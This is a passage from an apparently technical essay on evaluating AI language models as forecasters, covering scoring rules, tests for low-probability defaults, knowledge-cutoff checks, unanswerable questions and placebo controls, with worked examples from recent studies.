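PaLM 2's separate scores for events that happened and events that did not confirm that it had some information about which would happen. A constant forecast of 25% would have scored 0.56 on the events that happened and 0.06 on those that did not. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but scores much worse on the events that happened because they are rarer, so a gap between the two scores is not evidence of bias. PaLM 2 beat the constant forecast on both groups. Its score of 0.3407 on the events that happened also implies that it gave them an average probability of at least about 42%, because an average of squared errors can't be smaller than the square of the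 average error. Since its overall average was 25.3%, it must have given the other events an average of about 20% or less.

The model's average forecast of 25.3% was about right, since about 25% of the events happened, while the market's average of 32.8% was too high. Lowering every market price by seven or eight points to correct this would have reduced the market's score to about 0.127 and closed roughly half of its gap with PaLM 2. The rest of the gap is small enough to be chance on 78 questions, although the plain prompt also beat the market on a second set, scoring 0.106 against the market's 0.141.

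The model's tendency to give low probabilities is clear only on the reversed questions. Those outcomes happened about 75% of the time, and the model gave them 60%. When converted back to probabilities for the original events, these answers scored 0.181, barely better than giving every event the same probability. The tendency therefore removed most of the model's advantage on the reversed questions, though it did no visible harm on the original ones.

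A general rise in probabilities only partly explains the results of the elaborate methods. If a method only raised every probability, its score should improve on events that happened and worsen on the rest. The prompts that used steps and expert roles fit this pattern. The superforecaster and both-sides prompts did clearly worse on events that did not happen, but not noticeably better on those that did. The prompt that started from a base rate did worse on both groups. These last three prompts made the model worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not, which a general rise in probabilities would not do.

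Pratt and colleagues were right that PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities and that this made it look better compared with the market. But its forecasts also contained real information beyond a general guess that most events were unlikely.

### Scoring "yes" and "no" events separately

To avoid rewarding low probabilities, Pratt and colleagues averaged the scores for the two groups with equal weight, as in the last column of the table. They called this average the Weighted Brier Score, and the market ranked first on it.

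*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a "stratified Brier score" that Wallace and Dahabreh proposed in 2012, computed separately for each outcome. They had noticed that when one outcome is rare, models can give it too little probability even though their overall calibration looks good. Two separate scores are a reasonable way to check for this, but averaging them to rank forecasters is a mistake, because forecasters no longer get the best score by giving their honest probabilities.

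Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and states *q*. With equal weight on the two groups, each event that happens counts in proportion to 1/*b* and each event that does not in proportion to 1/(1 − *b*). The expected penalty is proportional to

*p*(1 − *q*)²/*b* + (1 − *p*)*q*²/(1 − *b*),

which is smallest when

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*b*].

If a quarter of events happen, this amounts to tripling the odds of every event. To score best, a forecaster who believes 5% should state 14%, one who believes 10% should state 25%, and one who believes 50% should state 75%. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.31 by honestly answering 25% and a better 0.25 by answering 50%. The score was meant to stop rewarding a low default, but it rewards a default of 50% instead.

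A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe, as with the ordinary Brier score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that, in general, multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Forecasters then do best by exaggerating the probability of the outcomes that carry more weight.

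A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. They compared an ideal forecaster with one whose predictions were deliberately far too high. Over all observations, the ideal forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the other's was 6.96. On only the highest 5% of observations, the distorted forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The public makes the same selection when it asks who predicted a financial crisis and forgets those who predict one every year. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, as a calibration check does.

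The market had a better Weighted Brier Score than PaLM 2 (0.1746 to 0.1955), but this is weak evidence that it forecast better, because its prices were too high on average and this score favors probabilities that are too high.

### The arithmetic of a reversed question

The reversal test does not have this flaw, because it does not require knowing outcomes. It detects when a model gives a low probability both to an event happening and to the event not happening.

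Suppose a model's answer mixes a real estimate *p* with a default *d*, and the default has weight *w*:

answer = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wd*.

For the opposite outcome, the estimate becomes 1 − *p* but the default stays the same:

reversed answer = (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*) + *wd*.

When the two are added, the estimate drops out:

sum = 1 − *w* + 2*wd*.

The sum is 1 for a model that uses no default, 0.5 for one that always answers 25%, and 0.1 for one that always answers 5%. PaLM 2's average sum was 0.856, much closer to that of a model with real estimates than to that of one that returns a low constant.

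One sum cannot determine both the default and its weight. Each of these combinations gives 0.856:

| Default | Weight on the default |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 40% | 72% |

Asking more pairs of questions does not help, because under this formula every pair has the same sum. The difference between the two answers doesn't help either, because a small difference could mean that the default has a large weight or that the event's probability is close to 50%.

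An evaluator can get a single solution only by assuming something about the model's underlying estimates. If PaLM 2's estimates averaged 25%, as the outcomes did, the default would be about 25% with a weight of about 0.3. But the averages fit just as well with no default. The model may have estimated 32.5% on average, about the same as the market, and then stated every probability, original or reversed, seven points too low, which would be miscalibration with no missing knowledge.

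A third explanation is that the model sometimes overlooked the "not" and gave the original probability again. If its estimates averaged 25%, overlooking the "not" in 29% of the reversed questions would also produce a sum of 0.856. An evaluator can guard against this by avoiding negation where possible, for instance by asking whether a minister will "remain in office" rather than whether he will "not leave".

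The test also cannot detect a default of 50%. When *d* is 0.5, the sum is 1 whatever the weight, so a model that answers 50% to everything passes. If the evaluator looks only at the average, a high default on some questions can cancel out a low one on others.

If the probabilities add up to much more or less than 1, something is wrong with them, but the sum doesn't show whether information is missing. Probabilities that add up to 1 can still be wrong, whether or not information is missing.

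### Testing many forecasts for contradictions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the reversed question as one of ten logical tests. Another checks that rewording a question leaves its probability unchanged, and a third that "A and B" is rated no more likely than A alone. They asked each question separately so that a model could not get the second answer by subtracting the first from 1.

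They measured a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's numbers. For an event with probability *a* and its opposite with probability *a*′, this is

−2 log[√(*a*(1 − *a*′)) + √((1 − *a*)*a*′)].

Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the paper's chosen threshold for failing. Answers of 5% and 5% give 1.66, more than 160 times the threshold. Answers of 50% and 50% give zero, and the paper notes that a forecaster who always says 50% would pass both the reversal and rewording tests.

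OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the reversal test on 58% of pairs made from prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs made from news articles. It failed the rewording test, which involves no reversal, about as often, on 56% and 53%. Many of the failures on reversed questions may therefore be ordinary variation from one answer to the next. Because a count of failures mixes this variation with any lean, an evaluator looking for a lean should average the sums and record whether they fall above or below 1.

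Consistency is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Across the models tested, those with larger contradictions on reversed questions tended to have worse Brier scores on the market questions (a correlation of 0.60) but better scores on the news questions (−0.36). A test of conditional probabilities tracked accuracy much more closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove contradictions between opposites, the forecasts became more consistent but not reliably more accurate. Such an adjustment can remove a contradiction without adding information about the event, as when a model gives 5% to both an event and its opposite and both are changed to 50%.

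### Low numbers, "no" and bad outcomes

Pessimism and expecting nothing to happen are different leanings, though people often use either one to describe a model that gives low probabilities. The reversal test detects only a preference for low numbers. In an invented example, a clinic has a 25% chance of opening by June and a factory has a 25% chance of closing.

| Model leans towards | Clinic opens | Clinic does not open | Factory closes | Factory does not close | Sum of each pair |
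|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low numbers | 15% | 65% | 15% | 65% | 80% |
| Nothing happening | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Bad outcomes | 10% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

A model can pass the test even if it consistently assigns low probabilities to all events, or consistently assigns higher probabilities to bad outcomes than to good ones. To detect either bias, an evaluator needs to know which events happened and to include both welcome and unwelcome events in the questions.

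The distinction matters for interpreting *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, health and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. Each of 16 models gave the probability that the student passes and, separately, the probability that the student does not, as whole numbers from 0 to 100.

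Their measure, which they call skew, is the probability of success minus what the probability of failure implies it should be:

skew = success − (100 − failure).

Fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative skew. Cho and Koshiyama call the models with a positive skew optimistic and those with a negative skew pessimistic.

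But skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100. Swapping success and failure would leave it unchanged, so skew alone can't show which one a model favours. In the paper's worked example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The skew is −8, and the paper labels the response pessimistic, although the model rated passing more than three times as likely as failing.

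Cho and Koshiyama also report the two averages separately for six of the models, from a smaller pilot. The last column below is the midpoint between the stated chance of success and the chance of success implied by the answer about failure.

| Model | Success | Failure | Sum | Midpoint for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | 113.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 109.7 | 49.4 |
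| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 106.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 105.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | 103.7 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 92.3 | 47.3 |

The sums differ by about 21 points, but the midpoints differ by only five. Judged by the midpoints, the "pessimistic" Sonnet 4.6 rates success as slightly more likely than the "optimistic" Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do. These models differ mostly in whether they tend to give higher or lower numbers. The scenarios are fictional and have no outcomes, so it is unknown whether any model's estimates are too optimistic.

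Cho and Koshiyama partly discuss this. They note that GPT-5.4-mini puts both success and failure above 50, and describe that as joint inflation rather than optimism. They don't make this distinction in their headline count of optimistic and pessimistic models.

The study is still good evidence that models skew the numbers they write, and that the skew differs from model to model. When the scenario stated the relevant rate, such as an admissions rate of 25%, the models repeated it and the skew vanished. The skew returned when they had to supply their own number. This fits the idea that a habitual skew matters more when information is missing, though copying a number from the prompt is much easier than forecasting.

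Cho and Koshiyama compared raw and post-trained versions of 11 open models to see whether post-training changes this tendency. Post-training lowered the sum in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Some raw models often failed to give a usable answer, which weakens the comparison for the larger Llamas. Still, because the two families shifted in opposite directions, post-training probably does not push all models towards low numbers.

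Cho and Koshiyama treated answers of exactly 50 as refusals and excluded them, which limits the analysis's use for finding defaults. These answers made up between 2% and 30% of each model's responses. Including them changes the skew by no more than 1.3 points, as the algebra predicts for a default that the test cannot detect. The excluded answers may be the most interesting ones for someone looking for missing knowledge.

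Studies that compare forecasts with real outcomes also find leanings in both directions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. All three gave "yes" too much probability, by an average of 12, 7 and 14 points. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, which should make a lean look smaller than it is. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "yes" on questions about future scientific results, most other models favoured "no", and DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 also gave high sums in OptimismBench, but so did most of the models tested there. The lean toward low probabilities in PaLM 2 is a result for one model and one style of prompt.

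Spiro also found that the three models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.77 on average, and concluded that the models have the same failings. But a high correlation can come from models that know little about the individual events, even if they default to different probabilities. If one model always answers 5% and another always answers 50%, their errors vary only with the outcomes, so the correlation is exactly 1.

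### AI forecasters in late 2026

The scores of PaLM 2 and the models that Spiro tested are now out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which no AI system had done before. These questions often concern one-off events, for which historical rates are less useful.

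The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

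A later contest does not depend on that baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

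The leading systems do more than give a single model a plain prompt. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it for relevance and combines forecasts from several models. A system like this fills many of the gaps in a model's knowledge before the model gives a probability. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how the underlying model would answer without a search when it has never heard of the minister in the question.

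Elementary contradictions are probably also rarer now. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, though they still sometimes misapply probability. If so, the reversal test will catch fewer defaults, because such an agent can answer the reversed question by subtracting its default from 100%.

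Low probabilities can still be wrong when the past is a poor guide. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. One surprise doesn't show that 5% was wrong, but Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. These forecasters had plenty of information about AI, so their low numbers look more like miscalibration than a default.

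## Choosing questions that show whether the model has the information

An evaluator needs questions for which it is clear in advance whether the model has the relevant facts, because a poor score or a contradictory pair of answers doesn't show whether the model lacked information. If the model's probabilities vary sensibly where it has the facts but barely vary where it lacks them, it is probably giving a default probability when it lacks the facts.

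### Four groups of questions

A test set needs four groups of questions, shown here with invented examples.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts the model has | Will a long-serving and much-reported minister leave office by June? |
| Facts the model lacks | Will a minister who took office after the model's training leave by June? |
| Invented entities | Will the fisheries minister of a country that does not exist leave by June? |
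| Outcomes nobody can know | Ten ministers will draw lots in June, and one must leave. Will it be this one? |

The questions in every group should be about the same kind of event. If the familiar questions were about ministers and the unfamiliar ones about football, a difference in the probabilities might only reflect how often ministers resign and how often teams win.

A model can lack facts because they are recent, obscure or private. Private facts are the safest choice, because they have never been in any training data. An evaluator could draw questions from a company's own records, such as whether a late delivery arrived by Friday.

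Obscure facts are harder to find, since a model may have read almost anything public. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, avoided this problem by calculating new ones from public datasets on health, jobs and company finance. They picked subgroups at random and computed averages, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Nobody is likely to have published that figure, but a model that knows how weight varies with diabetes can still make a fair estimate. The models' estimates were worth about as much as five random samples from the population. Questions like these test partial knowledge, so they don't belong with questions on which a model has no relevant information.

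The evaluator should search for the name of each invented entity, because it may belong to someone real. For outcomes nobody can know, it helps to use odds other than 50%. A model that defaults to 50% will look perfectly informed about a coin toss, but not about whether a particular minister will be chosen by lot from a group of ten.

### Finding out what the model knows

To sort the questions, the evaluator should ask the model for the underlying facts, such as who holds the post, since when, and whether his party still supports him. The evaluator can't sort them by the model's probabilities, because the test is meant to examine those probabilities. The factual questions should go in separate conversations from the forecast so that they don't influence it.

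A wrong answer to one wording of a question is not enough to show that a model lacks the information. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took trivia questions that two small open models had answered wrongly and asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and different amounts of randomness in the replies. They checked that the paraphrases gave no hints, and they counted the knowledge as accessible if any version produced the right answer. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were about facts the model could produce under some other version.

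Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, which gave much the same classification as all 30. Ten can still miss a fact the model has, because only 13–17% of the paraphrases worked for a typical recoverable question. At a 15% success rate, all ten would fail about one time in five if each succeeded or failed independently.

Luck can cause the opposite mistake, because someone guessing at a yes-or-no question will almost certainly be right at least once in ten tries. The evaluator should therefore ask open questions, such as what the minister's name is, or require the model to be right most of the time.

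Sometimes a model has a new fact but answers with the old one. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *ViAdminShift*, using a reform that cut Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025. They asked 67 models which province various places belonged to. Twenty answered correctly at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform, and the study counted these as knowing about it. When the question gave an old address and mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20, including GPT-6, named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised that share to 100% for six models. An evaluator who asked only the plain question would have concluded that most of the 20 models knew nothing about the reform.

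The wording of a question can also give away the answer. MiniMax-M3 failed the knowledge test, but its accuracy rose from zero to 43% when the question mentioned the reform, probably because it guessed a plausible neighbouring province. Mentioning only a date had little effect. Phan and Nguyen also asked about places whose province had not changed. When the question mentioned a date or the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some of them in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points. Without these unchanged places, a model that had only learned to expect change could appear well informed.

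A model that has the main facts about an event may still lack the details. GPT-6 named the successor of every abolished province, but gave the new name of a renamed ward (the smallest unit) only 40% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Similarly, a model may correctly name a minister but have no information about the scandal that threatens him, so the evaluator has to test whether the model has the facts on which the forecast depends.

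### Cutoff dates are only a guide

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff can test for facts it lacks, but the stated cutoff can be wrong. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that date was September 2023. The paper lists the developer's stated cutoff as July 2024 and the model's own answer as September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, so it had only partial knowledge of events from the nearly two years before its stated cutoff of January 2025.

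*Dated Data* (2024) helps explain why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff. Collections of web pages contain many old copies, and deduplication is imperfect. The effective cutoff also varies by source, so a model may be up to date on elections but years behind on tax law.

A model can also have information about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since the visit was already under discussion in October. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) add in *ForecastBench* that post-training can introduce later information.

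Paleka and colleagues suggest treating the model's release date as the latest possible date for its information, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date doesn't work as a limit if the developer later adds recent facts to the hidden instructions of a chat product. ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet, but this means waiting for the outcomes.

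Waiting also avoids questions written with the outcome in mind. Paleka and colleagues cite a question, generated from a news report, that nobody would have asked in advance: whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the questions in the set it came from right by using shortcuts.

The evaluator should also control which date the model treats as today's. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) points out that the template around a prompt can insert a knowledge cutoff and today's date without the user seeing them. For two Llama models, the inserted dates that lowered accuracy by at least ten points led to refusals or remarks about the date in 11–52% of replies. An evaluator could easily mistake those refusals for missing knowledge. Putting the same date in every question is safest. Phan and Nguyen found that a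 date in the question usually worked better than one in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation).

### Five kinds of unanswerable question

Questions about invented entities are only one kind that a model should recognise as faulty. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 100 school maths problems unanswerable in five ways and gave them to four models. Another model then scored how clearly each reply acknowledged the fault, from 0 for a confident answer to 1 for an explicit refusal or warning. The table shows the range of average scores, along with invented forecasting equivalents.

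| Kind of question | Recognition | A forecasting equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 0.92–0.95 | Will the minister leave by the deadline? (No name or date) |
| Fabricated evidence | 0.78–0.90 | A question that cites a poll nobody conducted |
| Value not yet knowable | 0.36–0.74 | What share of the vote will he win next year? |
| Fabricated entity | 0.33–0.67 | A question about the minister of an invented country |
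| Impossible premise | 0.07–0.47 | Will he resign before the day he was born? |

Three of the four models scored 0.07 or 0.08 on problems with impossible premises. The fourth, the small open model phi4-mini, scored 0.47, although it did worst on the ordinary problems.

These models are old, and one of them, gpt-4o-mini, was also the judge. The prompt included a request for a final number, which encouraged the models to calculate one. The exact scores are therefore less useful than the spread. A model that reliably notices a missing quantity may still accept an invented country, so an evaluator can't test one kind and assume the rest. A missing quantity is easier to notice because the gap is visible in the text, whereas to notice an invented country, the model has to recognise that it has no knowledge of it.

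The right response is different when the question asks for a probability. Nobody knows the result of a vote next year, but a forecaster can still reasonably estimate a side's chance of winning. If an event is impossible, the correct probability is 0%. Golsefid's scoring would count both answers as failures, so the evaluator needs other criteria for them.

### Supplying the missing fact

Once a question is in the right group, the evaluator can test whether a missing fact explains the model's probability by asking for the probability, then asking again in a new conversation with the fact included. If the model gave 5% because it had never heard of the minister, telling it that he has announced his departure should raise its answer to nearly 100%. A probability that depends only on chance should not change. If ten ministers are drawing lots, for example, telling the model how popular one of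 them is should leave its answer for him at 10%.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) shows the idea working in a very simple setting. The researchers trained a model on made-up questions with two possible answers. Some questions had a fixed answer that the model could learn, others had a random one, and a marker in each question showed which kind it was. In the two examples the paper shows, the model at first gave both answers about the same probability. The researchers then put a copy of the question, with an answer, in front of the prompt. On questions with a fixed answer, the model gave more probability to the answer it had just seen, even if that answer was wrong. On random questions its probabilities didn't change, which suggests that the initial 50% had a different cause in each case.

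Ordinary language is less clear-cut, because it lacks the marker and most facts don't settle the question. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 forecasting questions, first alone and then with up to ten news excerpts from before each question's date. The news improved all four models' Brier scores on sport and worsened all four on entertainment, though there were only 25 questions on each subject. In one example, a model correctly rated it unlikely that US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025, then reversed its forecast after reading headlines that called this likely. In another, news about a trucking show called MATS led a model to misread a question about an academic programme with the same initials.

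The stated probability therefore has to move in the right direction and by a sensible amount, which is easiest to judge when the added fact nearly settles the question. Even then, a large change doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact. It may have known the fact but not used it until the prompt mentioned it, so the separate check of its knowledge has to come first.

### When the added evidence is empty

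A model may also react to text that only looks informative. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. Such short-term movements are close to a coin toss. All 40 cases were from after every model's training cutoff, and the price rose in half of them. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted giving any probability, even 50%, as a commitment.

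| What the model saw | Committed |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The stated probabilities changed much less. Their average distance from 50 rose only from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel, so someone who looked only at the probabilities would have missed most of the change in behaviour. But these averages don't show that each model's estimate stayed nearly the same. Models were asked for a probability only if they chose to answer, so the first average probably covers about 30 answers and the second about 260, from a different mix of models.

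In a separate test with 24 events, Aggarwal checked whether the information in the panel mattered by replacing real figures with the same asset's figures from another date. The altered panel looked plausible and contained no inconsistencies.

| Panel | Committed |
|---|---|
| Short panel with a few real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, technical indicators fabricated | 38.3% |
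| Full panel, every figure fabricated | 36.8% |

The paper sometimes calls the short panel "no panel", but it contained a price and some indicators. The 37.6% and the 54.0% aren't comparable, because the cases and panels here differ from those in the first table. The fully fabricated panel had almost the same effect as the real one, with a difference of 0.8 points (90% interval from 4.5 points lower to 2.7 points higher).

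Aggarwal also asked matched questions that a panel did answer, such as whether a certain indicator was above 42.6. Without them, a model that declined every question would have looked perfect. In a run covering cryptocurrency, sport and weather, the 12 models answered 859 of 864 of these questions and got only one wrong, which shows that they could read the panels.

Giving a probability isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model could reasonably answer 50%. With the full panel, the models gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50 in only 7.5% of cases. But their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%. Given one price that rose and one that didn't, they ranked the pair correctly only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models tended to agree with each other and to follow recent price trends, so they might have done better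 on 40 cases from a different period in the market.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the test with fabricated panels, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4.2% of cases with the short panel, 62.5% with the real one and 70.8% with the fabricated one. Three other models committed almost every time, whichever panel they saw. Four never committed, although one of those mostly gave replies that the software couldn't read. The remaining two changed only slightly from panel to panel.

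When Aggarwal gave the models a short instruction to decide first whether the question was knowable, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Aggarwal also trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to decline when the outcome was random and to answer when the evidence settled the question. The training used 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Afterwards, the model's commitment on the original 40 cases was zero, and it still answered the questions that the evidence settled. A further test with 240 questions showed that it had not simply learned to decline questions about the future. The test was needed because every unpredictable question in the cryptocurrency, sport and weather tests contained the word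 "will" and none of the answerable ones did. The model answered nearly all the future questions that were a matter of calculation, and declined every question about a die that someone had already rolled and covered.

The results of the training depended on the answer format. When the format left no room for reasoning, the trained models got only 46–78% of the answerable questions right, compared with 89–99% when they could reason. Without room to reason, one model trained on a slightly smaller set also committed to an answer on all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 10% and 90%. Although the training corrected the models' decisions about whether to answer, it seems to have given them a new number to state by habit. In the format without reasoning, the main group of trained models stated an average confidence of 84%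 on answerable questions and was right 57% of the time.

Aggarwal acknowledges other limits. The weather panels included a real rain forecast, which has some value even ten days ahead, so a model that relied on it may have been right to answer. Each test had only 24 to 40 cases per condition, with one reply per case, and the training result comes from one small model.

### Every information test needs a placebo

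Aggarwal's main result is about whether a model chooses to answer, but stated probabilities can move for the same reason. In another test, with 16 cryptocurrency events, the average distance of committed answers from 50 rose from 0 to 7.0 points as the panel grew from no indicators to seven. If a model moves from 50% to 57% when an evaluator adds a fact, the cause may be the fact itself or just the presence of more official-looking text.

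A placebo separates the two. It is text with the same length and tone as the real fact but no bearing on the outcome. For the minister, the real fact could be that he has told parliament he will step down on 1 May, and the placebo could be that he has told parliament his ministry's annual report will appear on 1 May. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | No added text | Real fact | Placebo | Effect of the fact itself |
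|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 92% | 6% | 86 points |
| Model B | 5% | 30% | 28% | 2 points |

Both models moved when they saw the real fact, but only Model A used it. Model B would have reacted to almost any announcement.

A false statement is not always a placebo. If the evaluator invents a resignation and the model cannot detect the lie, the model should raise its probability, just as the model in the artificial experiment moved towards wrong answers. Aggarwal's fabricated panel worked as a placebo because the real panel contained almost no information about the outcome either.

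It also helps to include facts that should lower the probability, such as a new agreement that keeps the minister's coalition together until autumn. Without them, a model that raises its probability whenever any fact is added would look responsive to evidence.

### What the prompt should ask for

The same model can seem to have the information, lack it or avoid the question, depending on what kind of answer the prompt allows. A prompt that demands only a number gives complete data and matches how a lot of software uses models. But it also encourages the model to give default numbers when it lacks the information, and these are hard to tell apart from its estimates.

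Allowing models to answer "I don't know" reveals some of their missing knowledge. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting that answer, confident errors that no rewording could correct fell from 36% to 4% of all wrong answers, while expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of errors that rewording could correct barely changed, from 62% to 64%. This suggests that the models mostly expressed doubt about things they didn't know. However, the method makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because a question no longer counted as a confident error if the model expressed doubt under any one of the tested versions.

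An "I don't know" isn't proof of missing knowledge either. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions even about the period it knew best. The wording of the instruction about abstaining probably matters too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses several versions, including "Never abstain", a plain invitation to say "I don't know", and an instruction to abstain below a stated chance of being right. An evaluator should use the same wording for every group of questions.

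Some researchers assign a score to declining to answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a threshold of 0.85 means that a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 85%. That works for facts but not for probabilities. Suppose the evaluator uses the Brier score and gives "I don't know" a fixed penalty of 0.16. A forecaster who honestly states a probability *p* for an event expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is above 0.16 whenever *p* is between 20% and 80%. The forecaster would do best to decline every question in that range, even one about a coin toss it knows to be fair. The rule would penalize uncertainty in general, when the evaluator wants to detect missing knowledge.

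For forecasts, the most useful format is a probability with a statement of its basis. The prompt can ask whether the number comes from specific facts about this case, from a general rate for similar cases, or from neither, and the model should name the facts or the group of similar cases. This gives the evaluator something to check, which a second number for confidence does not. If a model gives a minister 5% because of his large majority, the evaluator can check whether he has one. If it cites the usual turnover of ministers, the evaluator can see that it used a base rate. Aggarwal's results offer some indirect support. When the models had to start by classifying the questions that had full panels, they classified 90% of them as unpredictable, but their decisions to answer had not reflected that judgement.

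The model may still invent its explanation after the fact. Asking for the explanation before the number doesn't solve this and can change the number, as it did for PaLM 2. Asking for the number first keeps it closer to what the model would have given without the extra question. The evaluator should also run the questions once with a number required, for comparison.

The groups of questions need to be fairly large for these comparisons. Phan and Nguyen calculated that with sets of 80 questions they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 percentage points, partly because many places shared the same old and new province. Eighty questions about one government would have the same problem, since a single election could decide all the answers.

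### What each kind of model should do

The table shows what to expect from two simplified models. One is miscalibrated and gives probabilities that are too low, but it indicates when it lacks information. The other uses its information well when it has any, but when it has none, it answers 5% without indicating that it lacks information. Real models can behave partly like each, so the evaluator should look at each group separately.

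| Questions | Miscalibrated model | Defaulting model |
|---|---|---|
| It has the facts | Higher for insecure ministers than for secure ones, but too low for both | Higher for insecure ministers, and about right for both |
| It lacks the facts | A general rate that is too low and that it describes as a general rate | 5% for very different cases, with no warning |
| It lacked the facts and the prompt now supplies them | Moves in the right direction but not far enough | Moves from 5% to a sensible number |
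| It lacks the facts and the prompt adds a placebo | Hardly moves | Hardly moves |
| Invented entities | Says that it doesn't recognise the country | 5%, as if the country were real |
| Nobody can know, and the question gives the odds | The stated odds, or a little lower | The stated odds |
| Nobody can know, and the question gives no odds | Somewhat below the true chance | Near the true chance if it recognises the kind of event, otherwise 5% |

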